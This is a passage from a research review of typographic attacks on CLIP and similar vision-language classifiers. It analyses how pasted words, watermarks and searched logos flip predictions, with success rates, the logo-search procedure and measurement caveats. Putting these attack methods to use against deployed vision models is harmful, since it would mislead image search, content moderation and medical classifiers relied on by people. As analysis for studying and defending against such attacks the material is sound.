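| Broad | Specific | 41.2% | 45.7% |
| Specific | Broad | 28.3% | 36.3% |

In the last two rows, the added word names none of the classes, yet many answers still changed. Five other CLIP image encoders showed the same pattern. The figures count changed answers rather than errors, since CLIP's original answer could already be wrong. Answers tended to change when CLIP had given the original one a low probability, so a small change in the scores was enough to replace it.

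Most of the changed answers had no obvious connection to the word. With a broad word and specific classes, the answer changed for 41.2% of pictures, and 45.7% of the new answers fitted the word. That means 18.8% of all pictures moved to a class that fitted the word and 22.4% moved to one that did not. With a specific word and broad classes, 10.3% moved to a class that fitted and 18.0% to one that did not. Still, 45.7% is far above chance. If the new answers were unrelated to the words, a broad word would fit about one in twelve of them, or 8%, assuming that each specific class belongs to one broad category and that all the words change about equally many answers.

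The wording of the class descriptions might be the cause, because "a photo of a dog" could also describe a photo of the word "dog". Lemesle and colleagues therefore tried descriptions such as "a red word label over a picture of a X". Non-matching words still changed 43% to 45% of answers from the specific list and 30% to 35% from the broad one, slightly more than before. Putting the added word into every description worked better. It cut the rate of changed answers for specific words and specific classes from 74.0% to 34.9%, presumably because the word no longer favoured the class it named. The rates for non-matching words were then 35.3% and 31.0%, so whether the word was on the list made little difference.

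### Does CLIP link a written word to the thing it names?

Lemesle and colleagues concluded that CLIP's image encoder represents the written word "dog" separately from a picture of a dog. In experiments, people take longer to categorise a picture when a word printed on it is close in meaning to the picture. To look for a similar effect in CLIP, the researchers compared each added word with CLIP's original answer using Word2Vec, a language model that gives similar vectors to words with similar uses. The similarities were about the same whether or not the answer had changed, and so were similarities in spelling.

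These tests compare the word with the original picture, not with the new answer, so they don't show whether "animal" pushes the classifier toward animal classes. A word that works through its meaning could change the answer equally well for a picture of a bear or a bus.

A further test did look for such a push. The researchers measured how similar the embeddings of 156 photographs were to one another, then added "animal" to all of them and measured again. All the embeddings became more alike, but the word had no special effect on the photographs of animals, and "person" produced nearly the same pattern. However, this method can easily miss a small effect. Suppose that a word adds the same vector $t$ to the embedding $u_i$ of every picture. The dot product of two pictures becomes

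$$(u_i + t)\cdot(u_j + t) = u_i \cdot u_j + t \cdot (u_i + u_j) + \|t\|^2$$

The last term is the same for every pair and makes all pictures look more alike. Only the middle term depends on whether $t$ points toward animals. If $t$ mostly encodes the presence of red writing, the part specific to "animal" will be hard to detect, even though a change of a few hundredths in similarity can be enough to flip a classification.

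CLIP's representations of pictures of written words have a lot in common. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, pictures of the words "Terrorism" and "Muslim" had a cosine similarity of about 0.98, mainly because both showed black text on white. After the team subtracted the average over 10,000 words, "Terrorist" and "Muslims" had a similarity of 0.52.

Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, removed the common part more carefully. They wrote each word on 96 background photographs and, for each background, made a control picture with a meaningless textured patch in place of the letters. Let $d_w$ be the embedding of the picture with word $w$ minus the embedding of its control, averaged over the backgrounds. The vector for the word is $d_w - \bar{d}$, where $\bar{d}$ is the mean of $d_w$ over the whole vocabulary.

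They compared these vectors with the average embeddings of ImageNet photographs, centred in a similar way. In a CLIP model, for 85.5% of 200 words, the class that the word names was among the ten closest of 1,000 classes, compared with 1% by chance. The measurement uses the encoder's output before the final step that produces the classifier's embedding, so it doesn't directly predict how often a word will change an answer.

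In an earlier test, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, used only the image encoder's final embeddings to match photographs to pictures of written class names. They got 10.6% right on ImageNet, compared with 0.1% for guessing and 56.7% for ordinary zero-shot classification with a simple description. CLIP's image encoder therefore does link words to the things they name, although much less strongly than CLIP as a whole links photographs to text descriptions. Lemesle and colleagues were probably wrong to conclude that the two representations are separate, but this doesn't affect their counts of changed answers.

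### Meaning or mere disturbance?

Writing across the middle of a photograph also hides part of the object. Lemesle and colleagues tested this in an appendix with made-up words. The real word "animal" changed 57.7% of answers, while "atipol" changed 26.6%, "alipil" 28.5% and the random string "mzwxnmsczp" 18.3%. Real non-matching words moved 22.4% and 18.0% of pictures to classes that didn't fit, which is close to the rates for nonsense. Both comparisons suggest that half or more of the changes caused by non-matching words come from disturbing the image rather than from the words' meaning.

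This estimate is rough because the control used only one real word. The appendix also doesn't identify the list of classes CLIP chose from. If "animal" was on the list, part of the word's advantage came from matching a class exactly.

Other controls show that disturbance can't explain everything, though most of them use text that matches a class. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed objects next to sticky notes with handwritten words, then digitally blanked the notes. One of OpenAI's larger CLIP models (ViT-L/14) got 99.1% right with blank notes but only 40.1% with the words. The words were unrelated to the objects, but each one matched a class because CLIP had to choose between it and the object's name. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, showed CLIP colour words printed in a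 different colour and asked for the colour of the ink. CLIP got about 20% right, compared with about 78% when they scrambled the letters but kept the font, size, position and ink the same.

The search by Qraitem and colleagues has the best control for non-matching words. They counted a success only if CLIP assigned the picture to the target class with the word added and still classified it correctly with a blank mask over the same area. The word therefore didn't change the answer just by covering the object, but the test doesn't show whether CLIP responded to the word's letters or its meaning.

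### Four kinds of non-matching word

The search turned up many words that work, and more of them appear in Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, in *Supplementary for Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*. They can be sorted by their most likely link to the target class:

| Added word | Target class | Likely link |
|---|---|---|
| cRown | Brown hair | Near-spelling, one letter from "brown" |
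| senors | Senior | Near-spelling, two letter changes |
| BING | Boeing | Near-spelling, two missing letters |
| KID | Child | Synonym |
| Retirement | Senior | Associated idea |
| katsu | Japan | Cultural associate |
| K-POP | South Korea | Cultural associate |
| Small | Smiling | Unclear, a few shared letters |
| VS | Brown hair | None evident |

Some words could belong in more than one row. "Senors" is also an English plural of "senor", so CLIP might connect it with older men. The supplement attributes the effect of "Small" to the word often occurring with smiling, but it gives no counts, and the letters "Small" shares with "smiling" are another possible reason. The supplement also lists logos with the words "Abacus" and "Arbys" for the class "Airbus" and suggests that CLIP associates certain brands or lettering styles with aircraft makers. Spelling is a simpler explanation, since two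 letter changes turn "Arbys" into "Airbus".

Individual pictures in *Reading Isn't Believing* (Noever and Noever, 2021) give mixed evidence on whether CLIP responds to a word's spelling or its meaning. With the word "beetle" on an apple, CLIP answered "bee". ImageNet has several beetle classes, and a classifier that relied on the word's meaning should have chosen one of them, so the shared letters probably decided the answer. Yet with "Grannie", a misspelling of "Granny", CLIP's answer still matched the object. Writing "poison" over a medical symbol with snakes changed the answer from "stethoscope" to "medicine chest", apparently because the meanings are related.

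Gjølbye and colleagues measured which kinds of link are strongest inside the encoder. For each written word, they checked whether its partner was among the ten nearest of 1,560 other items. The table gives the share of partners they found in a CLIP model, an untrained encoder and a language model that received the words as text.

| Partner | CLIP | Untrained encoder | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
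| Word that differs by one letter | 85% | 33% | 21% |
| Capital of a country | 55% | 2% | 60% |
| Synonym | 20% | 1% | 69% |

CLIP places "porsche" nearest to "porch", "perch" and "epoch", but "germany" nearest to "berlin". Among words that name none of the classes, those spelled like a class name should therefore change CLIP's answer most reliably, followed by associated words and then synonyms. This is a prediction, because nobody appears to have compared how often each kind changes the answer.

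### Are these all spurious associations?

Qraitem and colleagues describe all of these cases as spurious correlations, which they attribute to unrelated things often occurring together on the web. The correlations are spurious in the sense that a pasted "KID" is no evidence of a person's age, but that is also true of a pasted "child". Calling the association spurious therefore doesn't explain why a word that names none of the classes has an effect.

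Unrelated co-occurrence explains some cases better than others. CLIP may misread "senors" as "senior", or match most of its letters to the class name, without having seen the word in captions about old people. The case would then be an ordinary typographic attack with a spelling mistake. Materzyńska and colleagues found that CLIP can match strings of letters that have no meaning. They made pictures of 20,000 nonsense strings, and CLIP picked the correct string out of all 20,000 for 61.8% of them, compared with 76.4% for real words. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) cites evidence that the ability to read text appears abruptly during training, while the link to meaning develops gradually, which also suggests that reading text and linking it to meaning are partly separate.

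An encoder that links the synonyms "kid" and "child" has learned something true about English. The classifier errs by treating a written word as evidence of what the picture shows, and reading the word more accurately wouldn't prevent that. Cultural associations can be useful, as when a "K-POP" poster suggests that a street scene comes from South Korea. But a strong association can also be false or harmful. Among words that didn't contain "terror", "Muslims" was the closest to "Terrorist".

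That leaves words like "VS" as the best candidates for accidental co-occurrence, but some of them, like some of the logos, may have turned up by chance because the search was so large.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, varied how the added word relates to the picture. They wrote 579 class names on 30,940 ImageNet photographs that an OpenCLIP model had classified correctly. The attacks succeeded more often when the word was similar to the picture, which seems to contradict Lemesle and colleagues. But Wang and colleagues measured similarity with CLIP, so a word rated as similar names a class whose score is already close to the top score, and a smaller increase is enough to change the answer. They also found that a fair number of pictures were assigned to a class that the word did not name, even though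 every added word was one of the available class names.

The evidence lacks an experiment that varies how the word relates to the target class. Such an experiment could follow a standard task used with people. *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language* (2024) describes this task, in which people name a picture while ignoring a printed word. The word may belong to the same category as the picture, share its first sounds with the picture's name, or be unrelated. People name the picture more slowly when the word is related in meaning and faster when it shares sounds with the name.

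For CLIP and the target class "child", the added words could be "chlid" (a misspelling), "chili" (one letter different, with an unrelated meaning), "youngster" (a synonym), "playground" (an associate) and "copper" (unrelated). Each would also appear with its letters scrambled, to measure disturbance. Let $s_c$ be a picture's similarity to the description of the target class, $s_o$ its similarity to that of the original class, and $w'$ the scrambled version of word $w$. With $x \oplus w$ for picture $x$ with $w$ written on it, the effect of the word is then

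$$\Delta_w = \alpha\left[(s_c - s_o)(x \oplus w) - (s_c - s_o)(x \oplus w')\right]$$

The measure is the change in the log odds of "child" against the original class, beyond the change that scrambled letters cause. It also detects shifts too small to change the answer. If "chili" shifts the log odds about as much as "chlid", shared letters are enough to cause the effect. If "youngster" shifts them and "chili" doesn't, meaning matters more.

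Renaming the class would distinguish between two explanations for the effect of the misspelling "chlid". Suppose the description changes from "a photo of a child" to "a photo of a young boy or girl". The misspelling should lose most of its effect if it worked by sharing letters with the class name, but keep most of it if the image encoder misreads it as "child" and links that word to pictures of children.

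For associates such as "K-POP", researchers could count how often the word and the class name share a caption in LAION and test whether that count predicts $\Delta_w$ better than similarity in meaning does. Some of CLIP's associations could come from words and objects that appear together in the pictures themselves, as well as from captions. Gjølbye and colleagues found that DINOv3-H, an image encoder trained without captions, also places 60% of countries near their capitals and links written words to photographs of the things they name.

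## Which watermarks and logos pull a classifier toward a wrong class?

The best-known case is a Chinese watermark that makes many image classifiers more likely to answer "carton". It came with photographs that carton factories seem to have posted online and wasn't meant to mislead classifiers. Its effect on CLIP is weak. Logos that researchers selected from about 87,000 candidates have stronger effects, such as changing the label of a parking meter to "traffic light". Random logos from the same collection have little effect. Some of the effective logos share colours with the wrong class, some belong to a brand that sells it, and others have no visible connection to it.

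### The carton watermark

Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons (cardboard boxes) have a watermark across the middle, in Chinese characters, that names a carton factory or a person to contact there. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes an earlier finding that VGG16, a standard network trained on ImageNet, uses this watermark to recognise cartons. Ordinary testing doesn't reveal this, because none of ImageNet's test photographs of cartons have the watermark.

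Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, therefore created ImageNet-W by laying a transparent Chinese watermark over the centre of all 50,000 test images. The watermark repeats the word for "shortcut", which has nothing to do with boxes, but the networks still responded to it, so the presence of such characters seems to matter more than their meaning. The table shows some of the results, with changes in percentage points. The CLIP models are zero-shot classifiers.

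| Model and training data | Accuracy on clean images | Change in accuracy | Change in accuracy on cartons | Change in average probability of "carton" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 | +7.56 |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 | +0.82 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 | +0.01 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 72.7% | −4.9 | +12 | +0.03 |
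| CLIP ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 | +0.03 |

Li and colleagues conclude that CLIP also uses the watermark as a shortcut. That is probably right, but the effect is small. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so a gain of 12 to 16 percentage points on cartons is six to eight images. In the last row, CLIP classified about 1,800 fewer images correctly with the watermark. The average probability of "carton" rose by 0.03 percentage points, equivalent to only 15 images over the whole test set, and the real cartons account for about six of those. Nearly all the lost correct answers must therefore have gone to classes other than "carton".

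A weak pull can still change answers when "carton" was already a close contender. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which the watermark raises the scaled score of "carton" relative to every other class. The probability $p$ of "carton" then becomes $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{\delta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose the watermark doubles the odds of "carton", so that $\delta = \ln 2 \approx 0.7$. If a photograph has probabilities of 45% for "crate" and 40% for "carton", the watermark changes them to 32% and 57%, and the classifier's answer becomes "carton". In a photograph of a dog, the probability of "carton" might rise from 0.06% to 0.12%, which leaves the answer unchanged. The results for OpenAI's model fit this explanation well. Its accuracy on cartons rose by 12 points while its average probability of "carton" on the same photographs rose by only 1.75 points, so the answers that changed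 were probably near-ties.

The rest of the lost accuracy probably comes from having a large watermark across the image, regardless of its meaning. Lemesle and colleagues found that even made-up words disturb the classifier when written across the middle of a photograph.

CLIP never trained on ImageNet's labels, so it must have learned to link the watermark with "carton" elsewhere. Li and colleagues found photographs of cartons with similar watermarks in LAION, which makes the web the likely source. This is the closest anyone has come to tracing a misleading mark to CLIP's training data. But they reported examples rather than a count, and nobody has retrained CLIP without those photographs.

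### Other scripts and other classes

In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) looked for other classes with the same problem. They wrote random seven-character strings of Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters or numerals at random places on 998 ImageNet pictures. They then ran 20 networks trained on ImageNet, none of them CLIP, and measured how well each class's score separated the pictures with writing from the clean ones.

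Their measure is the AUC. With $z_k$ for the score of class $k$, $x \oplus w$ for a random picture with writing $w$ on it and $x'$ for a random clean picture, it is

$$A_k = P\big(z_k(x \oplus w) > z_k(x')\big)$$

A value of 0.5 means the writing has no consistent effect on the class, and 1 means every picture with writing scores higher than every clean one.

Chinese characters gave much higher values than the other three scripts. The affected classes included "carton", "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In the GoogLeNet network, 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to Chinese characters. For some classes, scores reliably fell instead of rising when the characters appeared.

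For the other scripts, the most affected classes were ones like "web site" and "book jacket". This is much less worrying, because writing is evidence that a picture shows a web page or a book. Chinese writing is evidence of a broom only in a collection where many photographs of brooms come from Chinese suppliers. Bykov and colleagues did not trace each class to its training photographs, but the carton case makes supplier photographs a plausible explanation.

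A high AUC doesn't mean that the writing changes the classifier's answer. Suppose the scores for "broom" follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the writing raises all of them by $\delta$. Then

$$A_k = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.95 requires a rise of about $2.3\sigma$. But most of the 998 pictures contain no broom, so $\sigma$ describes how much the score varies among pictures where "broom" is nowhere near winning. A rise of $2.3\sigma$ can leave it far behind the right answer. The 285 sensitive classes in GoogLeNet are therefore not 285 wrong answers that an attacker could produce at will.

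The ranking of scripts probably doesn't apply to CLIP either. An ImageNet network learns Chinese characters mainly as a texture that appears with certain products, whereas CLIP learned to read words in images by training on captions, and LAION-2B's captions are in English.

### The logo on two garbage trucks

The carton results come from adding a mark and counting answers. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, instead asked which parts of two pictures make their embeddings similar. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.) Their method, BiLRP, splits the similarity of two image embeddings $u$ and $u'$ into contributions from pairs of regions, one in each picture:

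$$u \cdot u' \approx \sum_{i}\sum_{j} R_{ij}$$

Here $R_{ij}$ is large when region $i$ of the first picture and region $j$ of the second together make the two embeddings more alike.

Two ImageNet photographs of garbage trucks had a logo with text in the lower left corner. CLIP's similarity score for the photographs was based on the logos, while the scores from SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two networks that learn from images without captions, were based on the trucks. All three networks correctly scored the photographs as similar, but CLIP could also give a high score to a photograph of a fire engine with the same logo.

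The researchers also measured the logo's effect on accuracy. They trained a simple classifier on CLIP's image features to tell apart ImageNet's eight classes of truck. It classified 85.0% of the original photographs correctly, and 80.5% after they inserted a logo into every photograph. The logo could then no longer help the classifier identify garbage trucks, and it presumably made some other trucks more likely to be classified as garbage trucks. The drop is modest, and it was measured on a classifier trained on labelled examples rather than on a zero-shot classifier.

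SimCLR and Barlow Twins also rely on irrelevant features in some images. On photographs of fish, all three networks responded mainly to the people in the picture. When the researchers kept only the fish photographs that showed people and rebalanced the classes, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins.

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these errors come less from the data than from the training method. CLIP has to match pictures with captions, and text in a picture helps with that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins have to recognise when two crops come from the same picture, and a person in the middle is enough for that. This explains convincingly why the networks differ, but the claim about data is less convincing. CLIP and the other two learned from different pictures as well as by different methods, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.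 Apple's experiment also shows that the data matter a great deal, at least for CLIP. A CLIP model trained by the usual method on images without text lost almost all of its sensitivity to written class names.

### Watermarks that researchers linked to a class

*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent measurements on watermarked ImageNet images. It compares CLIP with SigLIP, another model that learns from images and captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. The researchers trained a classifier on top of each image encoder for ten classes, including cat, husky, goldfish and church, then laid a transparent word over the test photographs.

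| Photographs | Word in the watermark | CLIP | SigLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | husky | −42 points | −16 points | 0 |
| Goldfish | church | −24 points | −12 points | 0 |

With 50 test photographs per class, CLIP's classifier got 21 fewer cats and 12 fewer goldfish right when the photographs were watermarked. These figures overstate the effect of a typical watermark, because the researchers picked the two pairs for their large drops. While training the classifiers, they also put each class's own name on its photographs to make the classifiers more sensitive to text. The watermark words are themselves class names, so this is a typographic attack in the form of a watermark.

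All three classifiers could have learned to use the watermarks, since the words always gave the right answer during training, yet the one built on DINOv2 lost no accuracy. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 doesn't attend to text because it was trained without captions. This may not hold for every encoder trained without captions, because Gjølbye and colleagues found that the newer DINOv3-H links written words to photographs of the things they name. The difference between CLIP and SigLIP is hard to interpret because the CLIP encoder in the test was also larger.

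A watermark can pull a classifier toward a wrong class even if its text doesn't name a class. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) pasted photographs of land birds and water birds onto land and water backgrounds and added a semi-transparent watermark reading "© PHOTOSTOCK" to some of them. In training, the watermark agreed with the type of bird 90% of the time, and the background agreed with it 95% of the time. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on these pictures was 97.3% accurate when only the watermark pointed to the wrong type, 91.9% when only the background did, and 66.5% when both did.

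The watermark alone did little harm, but it did much more when the background was also misleading. This is what the sums for "carton" would lead us to expect. A mark adds a roughly fixed amount to the score, which matters when the rest of the picture only weakly supports the right answer. Alavi also tested a CLIP encoder trained further on the birds and found effects in the same directions.

### Did captions protect against marks on chest X-rays?

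Most of the evidence so far suggests that learning from captions makes an encoder more sensitive to marks. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* reports an experiment that seems at first to point the other way. The researchers gave each of five diagnoses its own symbol and pasted the symbols onto chest X-rays. A symbol appeared on 81% of the X-rays with its diagnosis and on 9% of those without it, so seeing it multiplied the odds of the diagnosis by 9. They trained one network on the diagnosis labels and another on the radiologists' reports, using CLIP's method.

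They then tested both networks on X-rays where the symbols were always right and on X-rays where they were always wrong. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a patient with the diagnosis gets a higher score than a patient without it.

| Network trained on marked X-rays | Helpful symbols | Misleading symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Trained on reports, zero-shot | 0.946 | 0.165 |
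| Trained on labels, then on clean X-rays | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Trained on reports, then on clean X-rays | 0.897 | 0.648 |

The last two rows are the main evidence for the paper's conclusion. After further training on about 2,200 X-rays without symbols, the network that had learned from reports could often make the right diagnosis despite a misleading symbol, while the other network almost never could. The researchers think this is because a report contains far more information than five yes-or-no labels, so the network has to encode more of the X-ray to match it. It can then use those other features when the symbols disappear from the training data.

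The second row is the relevant one for a zero-shot classifier. With misleading symbols, the network ranked a patient with the diagnosis above one without it only 16.5% of the time, which is better than 0.1% but much worse than guessing. Training on text made the shortcut easier to undo but did little to prevent it. Even after the clean training, the network scored 0.648 with misleading symbols, compared with 0.819 for a network that had never seen the symbols in training.

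The network probably also benefited because no report mentioned a symbol, since radiologists wrote the reports before anyone added the symbols. Web captions, in contrast, often name the brand whose logo is in the picture. Training directly rewards an encoder for representing a mark when the paired text identifies that mark, as Bleeker and colleagues showed with their numbered pictures.

Kauffmann and colleagues found a less artificial case, also with chest X-rays. They examined PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, on two combined collections, only one of which included COVID-19 cases. Text-like annotations on the X-rays accounted for much of the similarity the model found between patients with the disease. A classifier built on the model reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over patients with and without COVID-19. But its accuracy was 100% on the older, COVID-free collection and only 75.2%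 on the other, where it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the patients without it.

Annotations like these are more like the carton watermark than a product logo. They indicate where a picture came from, and in the training data the source predicts the content. The same is true of factory watermarks, hospital labels and perhaps the garbage-truck logo. Such a mark helps the classifier while pictures come from the same sources, but misleads it when they come from elsewhere or when someone copies the mark onto them.

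### Searching 87,000 logos

People found the carton watermark by examining a particular network or class. In *SLANT*, Qraitem and colleagues made the first systematic search for misleading logos. They took their logos from CC12M, the web collection described earlier, where some images show only a logo. Using a CLIP model trained on LAION, they compared each image with several descriptions of logos, added up the similarities and kept the top 1%, about 87,000 images. In a sample of 200, about four were not logos.

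CLIP therefore both selected the candidates and was the model under test. The bank would omit any graphic that CLIP doesn't recognise as a logo, even one that would have misled the classifier.

To score a logo $a$ for a target class $T$, the researchers pasted it into the top left corner of every picture in a set $D$ and counted how often the classifier then chose the target:

$$S(a) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(x \oplus a) = T\big]$$

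$\hat{y}$ is the classifier's answer, and the bracket is 1 when that answer is $T$ and 0 otherwise. The formula doesn't subtract the number of pictures that the classifier would assign to $T$ without a logo, but this doesn't affect the ranking because that number is the same for every logo. With 1,000 pictures, scoring the whole bank for one target class takes 87 million classifications.

The manual check of the 50 highest-scoring logos for each class removed logos that depict the class but left some borderline cases. For example, the Apple logo stayed on the list for "iPod" because it doesn't depict an iPod, although it can be good evidence of one.

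### What the logos did to objects and to faces

The researchers tested the remaining logos on four ImageNet classes: traffic light, iPod, starfish and parachute. They pasted up to four logos onto each picture, one in each corner. For all four classes, CLIP's overall accuracy fell as the number of logos rose. Precision for the target class (for example, the share of "traffic light" answers that were correct) fell even more, in some cases to nearly zero.

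Precision close to zero sounds like a complete breakdown, but it takes very little to produce it when there are 1,000 classes. Suppose the logos move just 1% of the 49,950 test pictures without traffic lights into that class. That gives about 500 false answers. Even if CLIP still recognises all 50 real traffic lights, precision is

$$\frac{50}{50 + 500} \approx 9\%$$

while overall accuracy has fallen by at most one percentage point. Precision is the right figure for someone who searches a photo library for traffic lights and gets mostly pictures with emblems on them. The fall in accuracy says more about how many pictures the logos affect.

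The second test used two CLIP models and two collections of face photographs. The researchers had GPT-4 list pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "greedy" and "generous", and searched for logos that made CLIP choose the negative one. They averaged the results over eleven wordings of the description. As they added logos, the share of faces that received the negative adjective approached 100%. In one comparison, a single logo raised the share by 40 percentage points for "greedy" and by almost 60 for "cruel". The Adidas logo was among those that made CLIP more likely to choose "greedy".

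These rates are much higher than any reported for the carton watermark, but the task is also much easier to disturb. A face contains no evidence about greed, so both descriptions fit it about equally well, and a lead of 0.03 in similarity is enough to give one of them a probability of 95%. In object classification, the right class usually starts with a clear lead that a logo has to overcome.

There is also no right answer when the classes are "greedy" and "generous", so errors can't be counted. CLIP assigns one of these labels to every face even without a logo, and the logo changes which one. This could still do harm, because a company that sorted photographs of people this way would give worse descriptions to people photographed near certain brands. But since neither label has any basis, there is reason not to offer CLIP such classes at all, with or without a logo in the picture.

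Logos found by the same kind of search also made several CLIP-based detectors of hateful memes less accurate. The effect on adjectives also appeared in a larger model that writes text about images. Cropping the images or masking the logos partly reversed the effects in all the tests.

### Why the random logos matter

Pasting a logo onto a photograph could lower accuracy because of the particular logo, or because it covers a corner of the picture with something bright and unusual. Qraitem and colleagues therefore repeated all three tests with logos drawn at random from the bank. These random logos hardly changed performance, so the main cause must be something specific to the selected logos.

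The result for logos is clearer than the one for words, because random logos in the corners changed far fewer answers than made-up words did. The made-up words that Lemesle and colleagues tested changed 18% to 28% of the answers. The difference is probably partly due to position, since a corner rarely contains the main object.

The control also suggests that a logo that happens to be in the corner of a photograph usually won't mislead CLIP. Web images are full of logos, and if most of them misled CLIP, it would classify web images poorly. The risk comes from people who can choose the logo, and from systems that process many images containing the same logo, if that logo happens to be a misleading one.

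The control can't show how rare the effective logos are. If 1% of the bank, or 870 logos, could mislead CLIP, a random draw of 50 would miss all of them about 60% of the time. The search scores every logo in the bank, so a chart of all 87,000 scores would show how rare the effective ones are, and whether the top 50 score well above the rest or the scores decline gradually.

The control also cannot separate a learned association from an accident. The researchers selected the logos on training pictures and measured their effect on other pictures, so the effect on the encoder is real and repeatable. But some of the logos could still owe that effect to accidents of colour or shape, which such a large search can turn up.

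### Colour, brand or no visible reason

For the four ImageNet classes, the researchers saw some connection between the class and its logos. In their main example, the migrant-education emblem made CLIP label a parking meter "traffic light". They attribute this to the emblem's red, green and blue, but blue is not a usual traffic light colour, so a close colour match can't fully explain the error. The encoder may also respond to several small patches of bright colour next to each other, or to the emblem's shape.

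Recolouring the emblem would be a simple way to test whether its colour misleads the classifier. If a grey version has no effect but a patch with the same colours in another arrangement does, colour is the cause. If the grey version has as much effect as the original, the cause is more likely the emblem's shape or the classifier's recognition of it. The comparison with random logos can't separate these causes, because random logos differ from the selected ones in colour, shape and brand.

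The obvious explanation for why the Apple logo pulls a classifier toward "iPod" is that they share a brand. The logo contains no letters that could match the class name, and it doesn't look like a music player. Of the published examples, this one is the strongest evidence for an association learned from the training data.

The evidence that the model learned to link the Adidas logo with "greedy" from captions is much weaker than the evidence for the Apple logo. Captions complaining about greedy corporations could explain the link, but the logos for the negative adjectives ranged from corporate brands to generic symbols, which have no reputation for greed. The two adjectives start with nearly equal scores, so almost any small, consistent shift is enough to decide between them, and many of the 87,000 logos can produce one.

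This may also be why the connections are easier to see for objects than for adjectives. To make CLIP label a photograph of a parking meter "traffic light", a logo has to raise that score a lot, so that it exceeds the scores for "parking meter" and 998 other classes. A logo that has nothing in common with traffic lights is unlikely to do that. A much smaller change can switch the answer when CLIP chooses between two descriptions of a face's character. The closer the scores are to begin with, the less we can infer about what CLIP associates with a logo from the fact that it changed the answer.

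Even a genuine association may not last. Qraitem and colleagues note that advertising campaigns and public opinion change how people use a logo on the web, so a model trained on newer data could link the same logo to something else. A list of misleading logos therefore applies to particular models, and anyone who trains a new model has to run the search again.

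## How often do words and logos found by search mislead the classifier, and in which models?

The most effective artifacts found by search can mislead CLIP on up to 90% of test pictures, and some combinations of a word and a logo come close to 100%. Qraitem and colleagues reported these figures in 2025 after searching about 87,000 candidates for artifacts that change how a model classifies faces, aircraft and countries. Words misled the models most often and symbol-only logos least often. OpenAI's CLIP was the easiest model to mislead, but SigLIP, which uses a different loss, also had substantial error rates. All these rates are for artifacts that had already done well in a search, so they are a poor guide to how often a word or logo that is in a picture by chance would mislead a model.

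### How the search works

Qraitem and colleagues took three sets of candidates from CC12M, the web collection that also supplied the logos for *SLANT*: logos with letters, symbol-only logos, and words they scraped from the graphics. Each candidate's impact score for a target class is the share of pictures that the classifier assigns to that class when the candidate is pasted on. *SLANT* also scores logos this way, but here all the pictures come from other classes and the candidate is pasted at random positions.

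The attack also includes a search for the position where the artifact works best, whereas *SLANT* had used only the corners.

The classifier had five tasks. Three used faces, which it had to classify as male or female, into one of four age groups, or as smiling or not smiling. The other two were to identify an aircraft and to name the country where a photograph was taken.

Qraitem and colleagues searched with only ten pictures per class and found that the average success rate soon levelled off as they added more. In a task with two labels, scoring all 87,000 candidates once on the ten pictures from the other class takes 870,000 classifications, a hundredth of what *SLANT* would need with 1,000 pictures. But ten pictures give only a rough score for each artifact. If an artifact's true success rate is 60%, the score will typically be off by about 15 percentage points. That is enough to find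 strong artifacts, but not to tell which of two strong ones has the higher rate.

### What counts as a success

Qraitem and colleagues used the blank-mask check described earlier, which excludes errors that come from covering the object. They discarded every picture that the classifier got wrong with a mask over the area $l$ where the artifact would go. With $f$ for the classifier, $a$ for the artifact, $c^*$ for the target class, $x^{\neg l}$ for the masked picture, $c$ for its correct class and $N$ for the number of pictures left, the attack success rate is

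$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i \oplus a) = c^* \;\text{and}\; f(x_i^{\neg l}) = c\big]$$

This measure is stricter than those in most earlier tests of typographic attacks, which counted every error after the word was added. But it applies only to pictures the classifier would otherwise get right. If the classifier gets 60 of 100 masked pictures right and the artifact moves 54 of those to the target class, the success rate is 90%, although only 54 of the 100 answers went from right to wrong.

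The rule also makes models harder to compare, because it discards different pictures for each one. For a more accurate model, it keeps some difficult pictures that a weaker model gets wrong. If the more accurate model gets them right only narrowly, they are easy to flip, and the artifact's success rate can be higher on that model even though it shifts both models' scores equally. Measuring the score shift on the same pictures for every model would avoid this problem.

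A blank mask doesn't measure the effect of an ordinary colourful graphic in the same place. This probably matters little for logos, because random logos had little effect in *SLANT*, though that control used different tasks.

### How luck can produce a winner

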